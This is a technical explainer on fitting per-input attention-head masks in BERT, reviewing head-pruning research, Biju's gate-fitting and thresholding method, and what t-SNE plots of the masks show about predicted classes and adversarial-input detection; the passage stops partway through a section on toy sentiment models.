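# Sample-specific subnetworks in Transformers: choosing attention heads for each input and reading what is kept

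## What does it mean to give each input its own set of attention heads?

A Transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one per word or word piece, and refines them over a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one position in the text to another. Many of the results below use BERT-Base, a Transformer that Google released in 2018. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

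From 2019 on, researchers switched off many of these heads in trained Transformers and saw little change in test scores, but they removed the same heads for every input. In a bachelor's thesis at IIT Madras, *Sample-specific Attention Masks for Model Transparency and Adversarial Detection*, Biju (2021) chose the heads separately for each input. Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to ten language tasks in *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*. A sample-specific subnetwork (called an "input-specific attention subnetwork" in the 2022 paper) is the full model run on one input with only the heads chosen for that input switched on. The hope is that the choice of heads reveals something about how the model handled that text. Whether it does depends on what kind of set the chosen heads form, and there are at least three possibilities.

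### What one head computes

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. Layer $j$ receives a matrix $X_j$ with one row of 768 numbers per token. Head $i$ of that layer multiplies $X_j$ by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector for every token. Stacked into matrices, these are $Q_{ji}$, $K_{ji}$ and $V_{ji}$, and the head's output is

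$$\mathrm{Head}_{ji}(X_j)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{ji}K_{ji}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V_{ji}$$

The product $Q_{ji}K_{ji}^{\top}$ contains, for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector (64 in BERT-Base), keeps these numbers from growing too large. Softmax then exponentiates the entries in each row and divides them by their sum, so the resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying by $V_{ji}$ gives each token a weighted average of all the value vectors. If the row for "good" in "not a good film" puts a weight of 0.9 on "not", the head's output at "good" consists mostly of the value vector of "not".

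The layer sets the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix:

$$\mathrm{Layer}_j(X_j)=\mathrm{concat}_i\left[\mathrm{Head}_{ji}(X_j)\right]W_j^{O}$$

Each head's output is multiplied only by its own slice of $W_j^O$, so this product is a sum of 12 contributions, one per head. Removing a head deletes its term.

BERT learns in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to fill in hidden words in large text corpora. In fine-tuning, developers add a small classification layer that reads the final vector of the marker token, and they continue training on labelled examples for a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Below, "full model" means the fine-tuned network with every head on, and the "target class" of an input is the class the full model predicts for it, whether or not that prediction is correct.

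### Gates and masks

To switch heads on and off, Biju multiplies each head's output by a gate $g_{ji}$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{Layer}_j^{m}(X_j)=\mathrm{concat}_i\left[g_{ji}\cdot\mathrm{Head}_{ji}(X_j)\right]W_j^{O}$$

The mask is the list of all 144 gates. When every gate is 1, the formula gives the full model. A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, and the heads with a gate of 1 are called the retained heads. BERT-Base has $2^{144}$ binary masks, about $2\times10^{43}$, which is too many to try even for one sentence.

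Setting a gate to 0 replaces the head's output with zeros, which is known as zero ablation. This method is simple, but it removes more than the information specific to an input. A head might add nearly the same vector for every input, and later layers may depend on that vector. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of such experiments, Kadem and Zheng (2026) warn that zeros can push the network into states that never occur in normal operation, so a changed prediction may partly reflect the intervention itself. They also describe mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Mean ablation reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

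A mask over heads also leaves most of the network running. A residual connection adds the input of each attention block back to its output, so the token vectors still pass through when attention contributes nothing. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The formula above gates neither the residual connection nor the feed-forward network. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), which searches for the parts of a model that a given task needs, reports an extreme case. In GPT-2, on a task about comparing numbers, its method removes all 12 heads of one layer but keeps 569 of the 3,072 hidden units in that layer's feed-forward network. Attention accounts for only about a third of BERT's parameters, so a subnetwork with 20% of the heads is much more than 20% of the model.

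However, only the heads move information between positions. With all 144 turned off, the marker token's vector could not depend on the rest of the text, so BERT would predict the same class for every input.

### Removing the same heads for every input

The work that Biju started from is dataset-level pruning, which picks one set of heads to remove and applies it to everything. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, pruned models after training had finished. They scored each head by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the quantity that training minimises) responds to a small change in that head's gate $\xi_h$, averaged over the data:

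$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\xi_h}\right|$$

Without the absolute value, a head that raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others could score zero. Michel and colleagues then removed heads in order, starting with the lowest score, a tenth of the total at a time. BERT lost up to 40% of its heads with no noticeable drop in accuracy on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply. They also found that most layers can run on a single head, but they tested this one layer at a time. Later papers, including the one by Biju and colleagues, sometimes quote the result without that condition, which makes it sound as though the whole model could run on 12 heads instead of 144.

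Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, made the choice of heads part of training. Ideally the training objective would charge a fee for every non-zero gate, but a count has no useful gradient. They therefore treated each gate as a random variable that can land exactly on 0 or exactly on 1, and charged for the probability that it is not 0:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{xent}}+\lambda\sum_{i}\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr)$$

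Here $L_{\mathrm{xent}}$ is the ordinary translation loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping a head. Voita and colleagues started from a trained English–Russian translation model and continued training its encoder, the half that reads the source sentence. They removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads, which lowered BLEU, the standard translation score, by only 0.15. The last heads removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. But the encoder's weights kept changing throughout, and they saw some functions move from one head to another.

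That drift affects what we can learn about the original model from the surviving heads. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes between measuring a head's importance while every other head stays fixed, as Michel did, and measuring it while the others adapt, as Voita did. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, and if the other heads adapt too much, the survivors no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads.

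Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* that the choice of which heads to remove can matter little if the model is retrained afterwards. When they removed half of BERT's heads at random and trained the model for ten more epochs (passes over the training data), average accuracy on four tasks fell by less than one percentage point. They also removed half the heads from a translation model, including those that earlier work had marked as important. That model scored 29.35 BLEU, against 29.01 for one that had kept the important heads. In BERT, removing whole middle layers usually hurt more than removing the same number of layers from the top and bottom. Because every model in the study was retrained after pruning, the results show what a network can recover from but don't establish which heads it was using before.

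Dataset-level pruning has since become more effective. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) showed that Michel's procedure underestimates how many heads can be removed. Its method kept accuracy on MNLI at about 80% with over 90% of the heads removed. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) is a good indication of where such pruning stands in 2026. Its method groups heads with similar attention patterns and keeps one from each group. On a five-way sentiment task, BERT-Base scores 53.6% with all its heads, 52.7% with about 48% of them and 51.0% with 18%. These figures come after three epochs of recovery training. Two other methods, tested without this training, fell to about 38% at the smallest size, so some of the gap reflects retraining rather than a better choice of heads.

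In one representative run from the same study, Livertovsky and colleagues compared the heads their method selected with those selected by the strongest rival method. When each method kept 69 of the 144 heads, the two had 36 in common, while two random selections of that size would share about 33. When each kept 26, they shared 11, compared with about 5 expected by chance. So two methods that both work reasonably well can agree on hardly more heads than random selections would, at least at moderate sizes. This matters more for reading masks than for compressing models, because the surviving heads are only one of many workable sets.

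### Heads that matter for one input

All of these methods score a head by its average effect across inputs. Suppose a head decides the prediction on one input in a hundred, say on sentences with a double negative, and does nothing elsewhere. Removing it lowers accuracy by at most one point, so any of these methods might remove it, and Michel's score dilutes its effect a hundredfold. Biju gave this possibility as the reason for the thesis, since earlier work fixed one subset of heads for all inputs, while different subsets might be vital for different inputs. Michel wanted smaller and faster models. Fitting a new mask to every input takes more computation than running the full model, but Biju's aim was to see how the model handles a single text.

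Two results suggest that heads keep similar roles across inputs, but neither rules out a head that matters for only one input in a hundred. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second test set from different kinds of text and found that the effects correlated (above 0.5) with those on the first. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Organized Attention* (2025) ranks the heads of two networks by an entropy measure and finds the same few heads near the top and the same few near the bottom in all six batches tested. Both results average over many inputs, and an entropy ranking does not measure how removing a head changes a prediction.

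There is also some theoretical support for choosing heads for each input. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the data contain a known number of hidden features, and finds that heads can be pruned until roughly one per feature is left. If real heads specialise in a similar way, a sentence that contains only a few of the features should need only a few of the heads. The paper does not draw this inference itself, and BERT is much more complicated than the model it analyses.

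### Sufficient, necessary, selected

"The heads for this input" can mean a sufficient set, with which the model still predicts the target class when all other heads are switched off. It can also mean the necessary heads, each of which changes the prediction if it alone is removed. Or it can mean the heads switched on by a selector, an extra component trained to choose heads for each input.

A toy sentiment classifier with three heads, A, B and C, shows how much these differ. It adds up the heads' contributions, subtracts 1, and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. For one review, A and B each contribute 2, with B duplicating A, and C contributes nothing.

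| Heads switched on | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (full model) | 3 | positive |
| A, B | 3 | positive |
| A, C | 1 | positive |
| B, C | 1 | positive |
| A | 1 | positive |
| B | 1 | positive |
| C | −1 | negative |
| none | −1 | negative |

Head A alone is sufficient for the prediction, and so is head B, so neither is necessary. Removing the heads one at a time would make all of them look unnecessary, but removing A and B together flips the prediction. Kadem and Zheng point to the same difficulty in real networks, where two components that do the same job each look unimportant when tested alone.

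If C instead contributes −1.5, the full model scores 1.5 and still predicts "positive". Removing A drops the score to −0.5, so A is now necessary, and by symmetry so is B. But B alone still scores 1, so a sufficient set can leave out a necessary head. This is possible because necessity is tested with all the other heads on, and sufficiency with all of them off. Heads that push against the correct output also occur in real models. In Michel's translation model, only 8 of 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed one at a time, and for half of those 8, removal improved the score.

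A set can also be sufficient without containing any heads. The toy model predicts "negative" with no heads, so the empty set is sufficient for any review that the full model classifies as negative. The same holds for BERT and whichever class it predicts with every head off. A small sufficient set may mean that a few heads determined the prediction, or only that the input belongs to the class the network predicts by default.

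If a selector's training penalises the number of heads in use, the selector will probably settle on either A or B, and the choice may depend only on the random starting weights. If the rest of the model trains alongside the selector, the heads it switches on are the only ones that run for that input, so they form the actual computation. An ordinary BERT runs all 144 heads, and a sufficient set is picked out from them afterwards.

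Biju and colleagues define a subnetwork as a set of heads that is sufficient for a given input. With the model's weights frozen, masking all the other heads must leave its output class for that input unchanged. None of the retained heads has to be necessary, and the set doesn't have to be the smallest that works. In the thesis, Biju avoids searching for the smallest set because of the computation it would take.

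## How is a head mask fitted to a single input?

There are too many binary masks to try one by one, so Biju adjusts all 144 gates together by gradient descent on one input, then converts the result to zeros and ones. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, had already fitted gates to single images in much the same way for image recognition. Unlike Biju's method, their Distillation Guided Routing penalises every gate that stays open, which affects how long the fit takes and what kind of gate set it produces.

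### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang and colleagues worked with convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a set of learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. They multiply every channel by its own gate $\lambda$. In VGG-16, the network they studied most closely, this gives about 4,000 gates over 13 layers. They freeze the network's weights and fit the gates to one image by minimising

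$$-\sum_{i}P_i\log Q_i+\gamma\sum_{k}\lVert\lambda_k\rVert_1,\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the probabilities that the full network and the gated network assign to class $i$. The first term is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which is smallest when they agree. The second term is an L1 penalty, which equals $\gamma$ times the sum of the gates because no gate is negative. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. The loss doesn't use the correct label, so if the full network mistakes a cat for a dog, the gates are fitted to reproduce that mistake.

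All gates start at 1, so the gated network is identical to the full one and the cross-entropy has zero gradient. The penalty alone therefore determines the first step. All gates shrink together until the predictions start to change, and then the cross-entropy gradient counteracts the shrinking on the channels that matter for this image. Wang and colleagues take 30 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9. At those settings, a gate with no effect on the output reaches zero at about the 29th step, so a much shorter run would leave the gates of useless channels above zero. They keep the gate values with the lowest loss among those that still give the full network's top class. If no gate values from the run give that class, they set all gates back to 1.

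Gates can also rise above 1, up to a cap of 10, which lets the retained channels make up for the missing ones. The retained channels are therefore sufficient only in a loose sense, because they reproduce the prediction at their fitted strengths but might not do so at their original strengths.

On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, the method kept an average of 13.51% of VGG-16's channels. The top class stays the same by design, and the share of images with the correct class among the five most probable fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. In the supplementary material, Wang and colleagues report that the method kept 22.43% of the channels in the shallower AlexNet and 12.02% of the gated channels in the deeper ResNet-50. They also tried two simpler methods on VGG-16, one removing the channels with the smallest weights and the other those with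 the smallest activations, 2% at a time. Both kept about 89% of the channels. But these methods stop as soon as the top class changes and can't rescale the remaining channels, so the comparison overstates the advantage of choosing channels by gradient descent.

To test whether the retained channels matter to the full network, Wang and colleagues switched some of them off and left everything else on. Removing the 1% with the largest gates, about six channels per image, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84%. This is strong evidence that the largest gates belong to channels the network is sensitive to. Removing all the retained channels brought accuracy close to zero, but this result is harder to interpret because they didn't test removing the same number of channels at random. Losing any seventh of a network's channels might do serious damage.

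Wang and colleagues also plotted each layer's gates with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other on a plane. Images of different classes were mixed together in the early layers and separated in the later ones. Some grouping by class is expected because the loss includes the full network's class probabilities. But the gates also differed within a class. Pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three groups: fish seen from the side, anglers holding their catch, and a mix of difficult images that included a rotated photograph. For 100 classes, human raters compared groups based on gates with groups based on the network's ordinary activations. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of cases, the activation-based groups more consistent in 22%, and no difference in the rest.

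Wang and colleagues then used the gates to detect adversarial images, which carry small deliberate changes that make the network misclassify them. In early layers, the gates for an adversarial image resembled those for the original. In later layers, they became more like the gates typical of the class the attacker wanted. Different types of classifier, trained on the gates from one original image per class and its adversarial version, reached AUCs between 0.879 and 0.905. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random adversarial image above a random original one, so guessing would score 0.5. With more training images, the best score on the same test set was 0.919. The gates from ResNet-50 gave scores of 0.91 to 0.93, and those from AlexNet only 0.72 to 0.78.

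These scores cover a fairly easy case. All the adversarial images came from one attack method, which targeted randomly assigned classes. When the target class resembled the original, such as a tiger cat for a tabby cat, the two sets of gates were hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues left attacks without a chosen target out of the detection test because such attacks usually end in a similar class.

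Wang, Hu and Su (2019), from the same group, later extended the idea from single images to whole classes by extracting one subnetwork per class (*Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*). Wang, Su and colleagues (2020) then proposed two ways to detect adversarial images, based on subnetworks for single images and for classes (*Interpret Neural Networks by Extracting Critical Subnetworks*).

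Biju's thesis discusses a method for image networks that matches Distillation Guided Routing, but credits it to Liu and colleagues (2018). Biju objects that the method takes a lot of computation because it looks for the sparsest possible subnetwork. The L1 penalty only favours small sets and doesn't search for the smallest one, but the objection explains the main change in Biju's own procedure, which drops the penalty and removes heads after the fit.

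### Ten steps on one sentence

Biju starts from a fine-tuned BERT, freezes its weights and attaches one free number $p_{ji}$ to each head. A fixed function turns this number into the gate:

$$g_{ji}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\alpha(\log(1-p_{ji})-\log p_{ji})\bigr)}=\frac{p_{ji}^{\alpha}}{p_{ji}^{\alpha}+(1-p_{ji})^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$ the gate would equal $p$. Biju (2022), in the slides *Sample-specific Attention Masks for Transformer Models*, uses $\alpha=6$, which worked best in the experiments. This makes the curve steep in the middle, so small changes in $p$ move the gate quickly towards 0 or 1, like an on/off switch. For example, $p=0.55$ gives a gate of 0.77, and $p=0.6$ gives 0.92. Biju sets every $p$ to 0.5 at the start, so every gate also starts at 0.5.

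Biju calls this function a version of the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2017, but it involves no randomness. A hard concrete gate starts as a random number between 0 and 1. A formula like the one above transforms that number, and a further step stretches and clips the result so that the gate can be exactly 0 or 1. Voita's gates, described earlier, are of this kind. Biju replaces the random number with the trainable number $p$, which removes sampling noise from the fit. Biju also leaves out the stretching and clipping, so as long as $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gates can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them, and the fit alone never switches a head off.

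For an input $x$ with target class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log Q_y(x;g)$$

where $Q_y(x;g)$ is the probability of the target class when the heads run at gate values $g$. Each step runs the model forward, computes the gradient of the loss for all 144 values of $p$, and updates them. Biju takes ten steps. The thesis calls them epochs, but with a single input an epoch is one step.

In their equations, the thesis and the 2022 paper call $y$ the "expected model output", which readers could mistake for the correct label. The two are the same on authentic inputs, because both works use only texts that the full model classifies correctly. The thesis describes the masks as maximising the probability of the target class, so on adversarial inputs the fit favours the model's wrong prediction.

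This loss differs from the one in Distillation Guided Routing even without the penalty. Suppose the full model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. Wang's cross-entropy is lowest when the gated network also gives 0.8, while Biju's keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. Biju's gates can therefore raise the probability above 0.8, for instance by turning down a head that pushes the output toward "negative".

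The first step, like Michel's importance score, depends on the derivative of the loss with respect to a head's gate, but Biju takes the derivative for a single input and keeps its sign, which Michel's score discards. The step raises a gate if strengthening the head makes the target class more probable and lowers it if that makes the class less probable. A head that greatly reduces the target class's probability would therefore score high on Michel's measure but end up with a low gate in Biju's method.

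The two methods also take the derivative at different gate values. Michel's gates are set to 1, as in training, while Biju's are set to 0.5, which halves every head's output but leaves the residual connections unscaled. The model was never trained in this state, and a head that helps in it may be less useful when the other heads are at full strength.

Biju plots the gates for one randomly chosen input over the ten steps. They all start at 0.5 and spread to between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The gate function implies that $p$ moved only from 0.5 to between about 0.465 and 0.535. The fit stops long before the gates settle near 0 or 1, and Biju uses their order and relative size after ten steps.

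How far the gates spread depends on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into updates. Neither the thesis nor the 2022 paper names the optimiser used for the gates. Both mention Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, but only for a separate classifier that detects adversarial inputs. With those settings, $p$ would typically move by about 0.01 in ten steps, and the largest gate would reach only about 0.56. The plotted gates reach 0.7, so Biju probably used a larger learning rate or another optimiser.

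Anyone reproducing the method has to choose an optimiser and learning rate, and that choice could change the masks considerably, including how many heads they keep. If the model already assigns the target class a probability of 99.9%, the gradient is about 500 times weaker than at 50%, other things being equal. Plain gradient descent would then leave all the gates near 0.5, and the thresholding described next would keep all 144 heads. Adam rescales its updates to the typical size of the gradients, so the gates would spread out even on such an input.

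### From gates to a binary mask

To obtain the binary mask, Biju compares each gate with the largest of the 144 and keeps a head if its gate is at least a fraction $\beta$ of that maximum:

$$g_{ji}^{b}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g_{ji}\ge\beta\cdot\max(g)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Biju starts with $\beta = 0.8$ and runs the model with the binary mask. If the model doesn't predict the target class, Biju lowers $\beta$ by 0.2 and tries again without refitting the gates.

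For example, suppose a small model has six heads whose gates end at 0.70, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.31. At $\beta=0.8$ the cutoff is $0.8\times0.70=0.56$, and three heads pass. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.6 moves the cutoff to 0.42, and five pass. At $\beta=0.4$ the cutoff is 0.28, and all six pass.

| Final gate | Value of $p$ | Change from 0.5 | $\beta=0.8$ | $\beta=0.6$ | $\beta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
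| 0.70 | 0.535 | up | on | on | on |
| 0.61 | 0.519 | up | on | on | on |
| 0.57 | 0.512 | up | on | on | on |
| 0.52 | 0.503 | up | off | on | on |
| 0.44 | 0.490 | down | off | on | on |
| 0.31 | 0.467 | down | off | off | on |
| Heads retained | | | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Biju describes the retained heads as those whose gates rise fastest towards 1. In the example, this is true at $\beta=0.8$. At 0.6 the mask includes a head whose gate fell from 0.5 to 0.44, and at 0.4 it also includes one whose gate fell to 0.31. Fitting lowered both gates, but the binary mask runs both heads at full strength. A head whose gate fell can be kept even at $\beta=0.8$ if the largest gate stays below 0.625, because the cutoff is then below the starting value of 0.5.

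The reductions are also coarse. If the three-head mask fails, adding only the head at 0.52 might be enough to restore the target class. The procedure never tests that set, because the step to 0.6 also adds the head at 0.44. Adding heads one at a time in order of their gates would give a smaller set in such cases, but would require more forward passes.

Biju also keeps the head with the largest gate in any layer where no head passes the cutoff. This is meant to let information flow through the network, but the residual connections already allow that. With this rule, BERT-Base always keeps at least 12 heads, one per layer. Up to 11 of them can be there only because their layer would otherwise be empty, since the head with the largest gate overall always passes the cutoff. In Biju's plot for the single input, some retained heads lie below the cutoff for $\beta=0.8$, which Biju attributes to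 this rule and to lowering $\beta$.

The procedure always ends in a sufficient set, because $\beta$ reaches 0 after at most four reductions. Every head then passes the cutoff, and the subnetwork is the full model, which predicts the target class by definition. The procedure can also reach the full model sooner. For gates that range from 0.3 to 0.7, as in Biju's plot, the cutoff at $\beta=0.4$ is 0.28, so the second reduction already switches all 144 heads back on. An input that still fails at $\beta=0.6$ may therefore get a mask that keeps every head and can't show which ones matter.

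Such inputs are rare. Biju and colleagues report that the subnetwork predicted the target class by the time $\beta$ reached 0.6 for 98% of inputs. Most masks kept between 20 and 40 of BERT-Base's 144 heads (14% to 28%), though some inputs needed more. The thesis found the same typical range on authentic inputs from six tasks, covering film and restaurant reviews, news topics and pairs of sentences.

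The 98% figure is easier to reach because the fit optimizes directly for the target class, a failed mask gets a second attempt with more heads, and many of the tasks have only two classes. Neither work reports how often a random set of 30 heads, with at least one per layer, would give the same class. Without that comparison, we know that small sufficient sets are easy to find in these models, but we can't tell how much the fitted gates help.

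### What dropping the penalty gains and loses

Fitting a mask takes ten forward and ten backward passes. A backward pass through frozen weights takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass, so the fit takes about as much as 20 ordinary predictions. Finding the target class requires one more forward pass, and testing the binary mask usually requires one or two. This is practical for studying a few thousand texts but adds a lot of computation to a system that answers requests continuously. Biju and colleagues acknowledge the added computation at inference time.

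Distillation Guided Routing takes 30 steps, three times as many. The thesis says that thresholding without a penalty reduced the steps needed. This is plausible because under an L1 penalty, useless gates have to move all the way from 1 to 0, while Biju's gates only have to separate enough for a cutoff to divide them. But the thesis doesn't compare the same model with and without a penalty, and the two methods use different networks and starting values, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from dropping the penalty.

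Leaving out the penalty also removes the need to choose its strength, $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ can switch off heads that the prediction needs, and a small one leaves too many on. Biju still has to choose $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the number of steps, but can change $\beta$ later without repeating the fit.

The loss is easiest to see in the toy classifier from the previous section, where head B duplicates A and C contributes nothing. With gates, its score is

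$$2g_A+2g_B+0\cdot g_C-1$$

Raising $g_A$ or $g_B$ makes "positive" more probable, so both rise equally. Changing $g_C$ has no effect on the loss, so $g_C$ stays at 0.5. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ reach 0.70, the cutoff is 0.56 and C is removed. If they reach only 0.60, the cutoff is 0.48 and C is kept, even though it has no effect. Thresholding therefore removes an irrelevant head only when the gates of the useful heads have risen far enough above its gate. A penalty would have pushed $g_C$ towards zero regardless of the other gates.

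Either way, the mask keeps both A and B, although one would be enough. An L1 penalty doesn't necessarily solve this. If A and B are exact duplicates, running both at half strength gives the same output and the same L1 penalty as running one at full strength. If the two gates start at equal values, they would shrink together and both could survive. So the L1 penalty helps remove heads that contribute nothing, but it can't be relied on to choose between heads that do the same job.

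The size of a fitted mask is therefore an upper bound on the number of heads the model needs to reach its prediction on that input. The conference poster by Biju and colleagues describes the mask as the "most sparse subset" of heads that still gives the correct output, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that no smaller subset would do. If the mask for one review keeps 22 heads and the mask for another keeps 38, the second review may need more heads, or its gates may have spread apart less in the ten steps of fitting.

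A more recent technique, used in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), fixes the number of heads $k$ in advance and learns a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate head. At every step, the forward pass uses a binary mask that runs the $k$ highest-scoring heads at full strength and turns the other candidates off. A top-$k$ choice has no useful gradient, because a slight change in a score usually doesn't change the selection. The update therefore treats the mask as if it were equal to the scores, a trick known as a straight-through estimator, which lets the scores change gradually.

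With the straight-through estimator, the loss at each step comes from a binary mask of the intended size, which also avoids a weakness in Biju's conversion. His fit evaluates the heads at partial strength, and the cutoff then raises some of them to 1 and drops others to 0. In the six-head example, a head at 0.57 is set to full strength and one at 0.52 is removed. The binary mask therefore produces a different network from the one that the ten steps optimised, so Biju has to test it afterwards.

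The 2026 study fits one mask to a whole training set in two passes through the data, so it doesn't produce sample-specific subnetworks. In principle, the same technique could run on a single input with smaller and smaller values of $k$ until the predicted class changes. That would probably bring the mask closer to the smallest sufficient set, but it would require a separate fit for every $k$ and lose much of the speed that Biju gained by dropping the penalty.

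## Can the mask tell us which class the model predicted?

The evidence that masks reflect the predicted class comes from scatter plots. Biju fits a mask to each authentic input, uses t-SNE to reduce the mask's 144 numbers to a point on a plane, and colours the point by target class. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the positive and negative classes form distinguishable clusters. The masks also separate by class on AG News, whose four classes are world news, sports, business, and science and technology.

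A third plot adds adversarial inputs from SST-2. They fall among the authentic inputs of the class the model wrongly predicts for them. In one of Biju's examples, a favourable review contains "astuonding" for "astounding" and "lcoales" for "locales". If these misspellings make the model classify the review as negative, the review's mask should fall near the masks of negative reviews. Within each cluster, Biju finds that authentic and adversarial inputs are only moderately distinct.

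Biju and colleagues present the same three plots and conclude that the choice of retained heads depends on the class. Whether the plots support this depends on whether the plotted masks are binary or real-valued. The 2022 paper calls the plotted vector binary but writes it as $g(x)$, the thesis's symbol for the real-valued gates. A real-valued mask includes small shifts in all 144 gates, even for heads that the cutoff later removes, so two classes could form separate clusters while retaining the same heads.

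### What a t-SNE plot can show

The t-SNE algorithm, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, places similar masks close together. For two masks $m_i$ and $m_j$, it first computes how close $m_j$ is to $m_i$ compared with all the other masks:

$$a_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2/2s_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert m_i-m_k\rVert^2/2s_i^2\right)}$$

The algorithm adjusts the width $s_i$ so that every mask has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which the user sets in advance. Averaging $a_{j|i}$ with $a_{i|j}$ and dividing by the number of masks gives one closeness value $a_{ij}$ per pair. The points $y_i$ on the plane have closeness values of their own:

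$$b_{ij}=\frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE then moves the points to minimise $\sum_{i\neq j}a_{ij}\log(a_{ij}/b_{ij})$. A pair of close masks adds a lot to this sum if their points lie far apart, while a pair of distant masks adds very little wherever its points lie. The plot is therefore fairly reliable about which masks are neighbours, but the size of a cluster and the gap between two clusters mean little. The layout also depends on the neighbour setting and the random starting positions.

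The algorithm doesn't use the class labels, so clusters of a single colour are evidence that the masks contain information about the target class. We can't judge how much from the clusters, because masks that overlap on the plane may still be easy to separate in 144 dimensions. A more direct measure would be to train a simple classifier on some of the masks and test how accurately it predicts the target class for the rest. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports such an accuracy.

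Even a very high accuracy would be hard to interpret, because the target class is used to fit the mask. Biju has to obtain the model's prediction before fitting a mask, so the mask isn't needed to find out the class. The plots are interesting only if the class shows up in the masks because the model handles the classes differently, but it could also show up because the loss depends on the class.

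### How the target class shapes the mask

The following derivation, which does not come from the thesis or the paper, shows how much the named class can matter. Suppose a model has two classes, each with a logit, the raw score that softmax converts into a probability. Let $\Delta$ be the target class's logit minus the other class's logit, with the heads at their current gate values. The target class then has probability $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$.

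Biju's fit could name either class. The gradient of its loss with respect to a gate $g$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}}{dg}=-\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)\frac{d\Delta}{dg},\qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}}{dg}=+\,\sigma(\Delta)\frac{d\Delta}{dg}$$

Both expressions contain $d\Delta/dg$, which measures how strongly the head favours the target class on this input. The factors in front of it always have opposite signs.

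Suppose that $\Delta=2$ and $d\Delta/dg=0.5$. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the gradient of the loss with respect to $g$ is about $-0.06$ when the label in the loss is the target class and $+0.44$ when it is the other class. Gradient descent therefore raises the gate in the first case and lowers it in the second, although the text and the model are the same. Biju updates $p$ rather than $g$, but the direction is the same because, at the starting value of 0.5, a small increase in $p$ raises every gate by six times as much.

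The same holds for all 144 gates at once. Both fits start at 0.5, and their first steps are in exactly opposite directions. With plain gradient descent and $\Delta=2$, the fit to the other class moves about 7.4 times as far in that step. Adam evens out such differences in size, so with it the two masks would be almost perfect mirror images after one step.

From the second step on, the two fits have different gate values, so their gradients are no longer exact opposites. In Biju's plotted example, no gate moves more than about 0.2 from its start in ten steps. The initial direction may therefore still largely determine the final mask, but 144 modest changes can together produce a very different network.

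With more than two classes, as on AG News, the gradient for a fit to class $c$ is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_c}{dg}=-\left(\frac{dz_c}{dg}-\sum_k Q_k\frac{dz_k}{dg}\right)$$

where $z_k$ and $Q_k$ are the logit and probability of class $k$. A gate rises if strengthening its head raises class $c$'s logit by more than the probability-weighted average over all classes. Weighted by the class probabilities, the four gradients add up to zero, so no gate can rise in the fits to all four classes.

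### When this alone would separate the classes

Even if gates move in opposite directions on a single input, the masks can cluster by target class across many inputs only if many heads favour the same class on most inputs. If a head favoured "positive" on a random half of reviews, regardless of the model's prediction, its gate would rise about as often for one target class as for the other.

A toy sentiment model with four heads shows what such a head would look like. The model adds up the heads' contributions and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The table lists each head's contribution on one positive and one negative review, and which way its gate moves when the fitting objective uses the predicted class.

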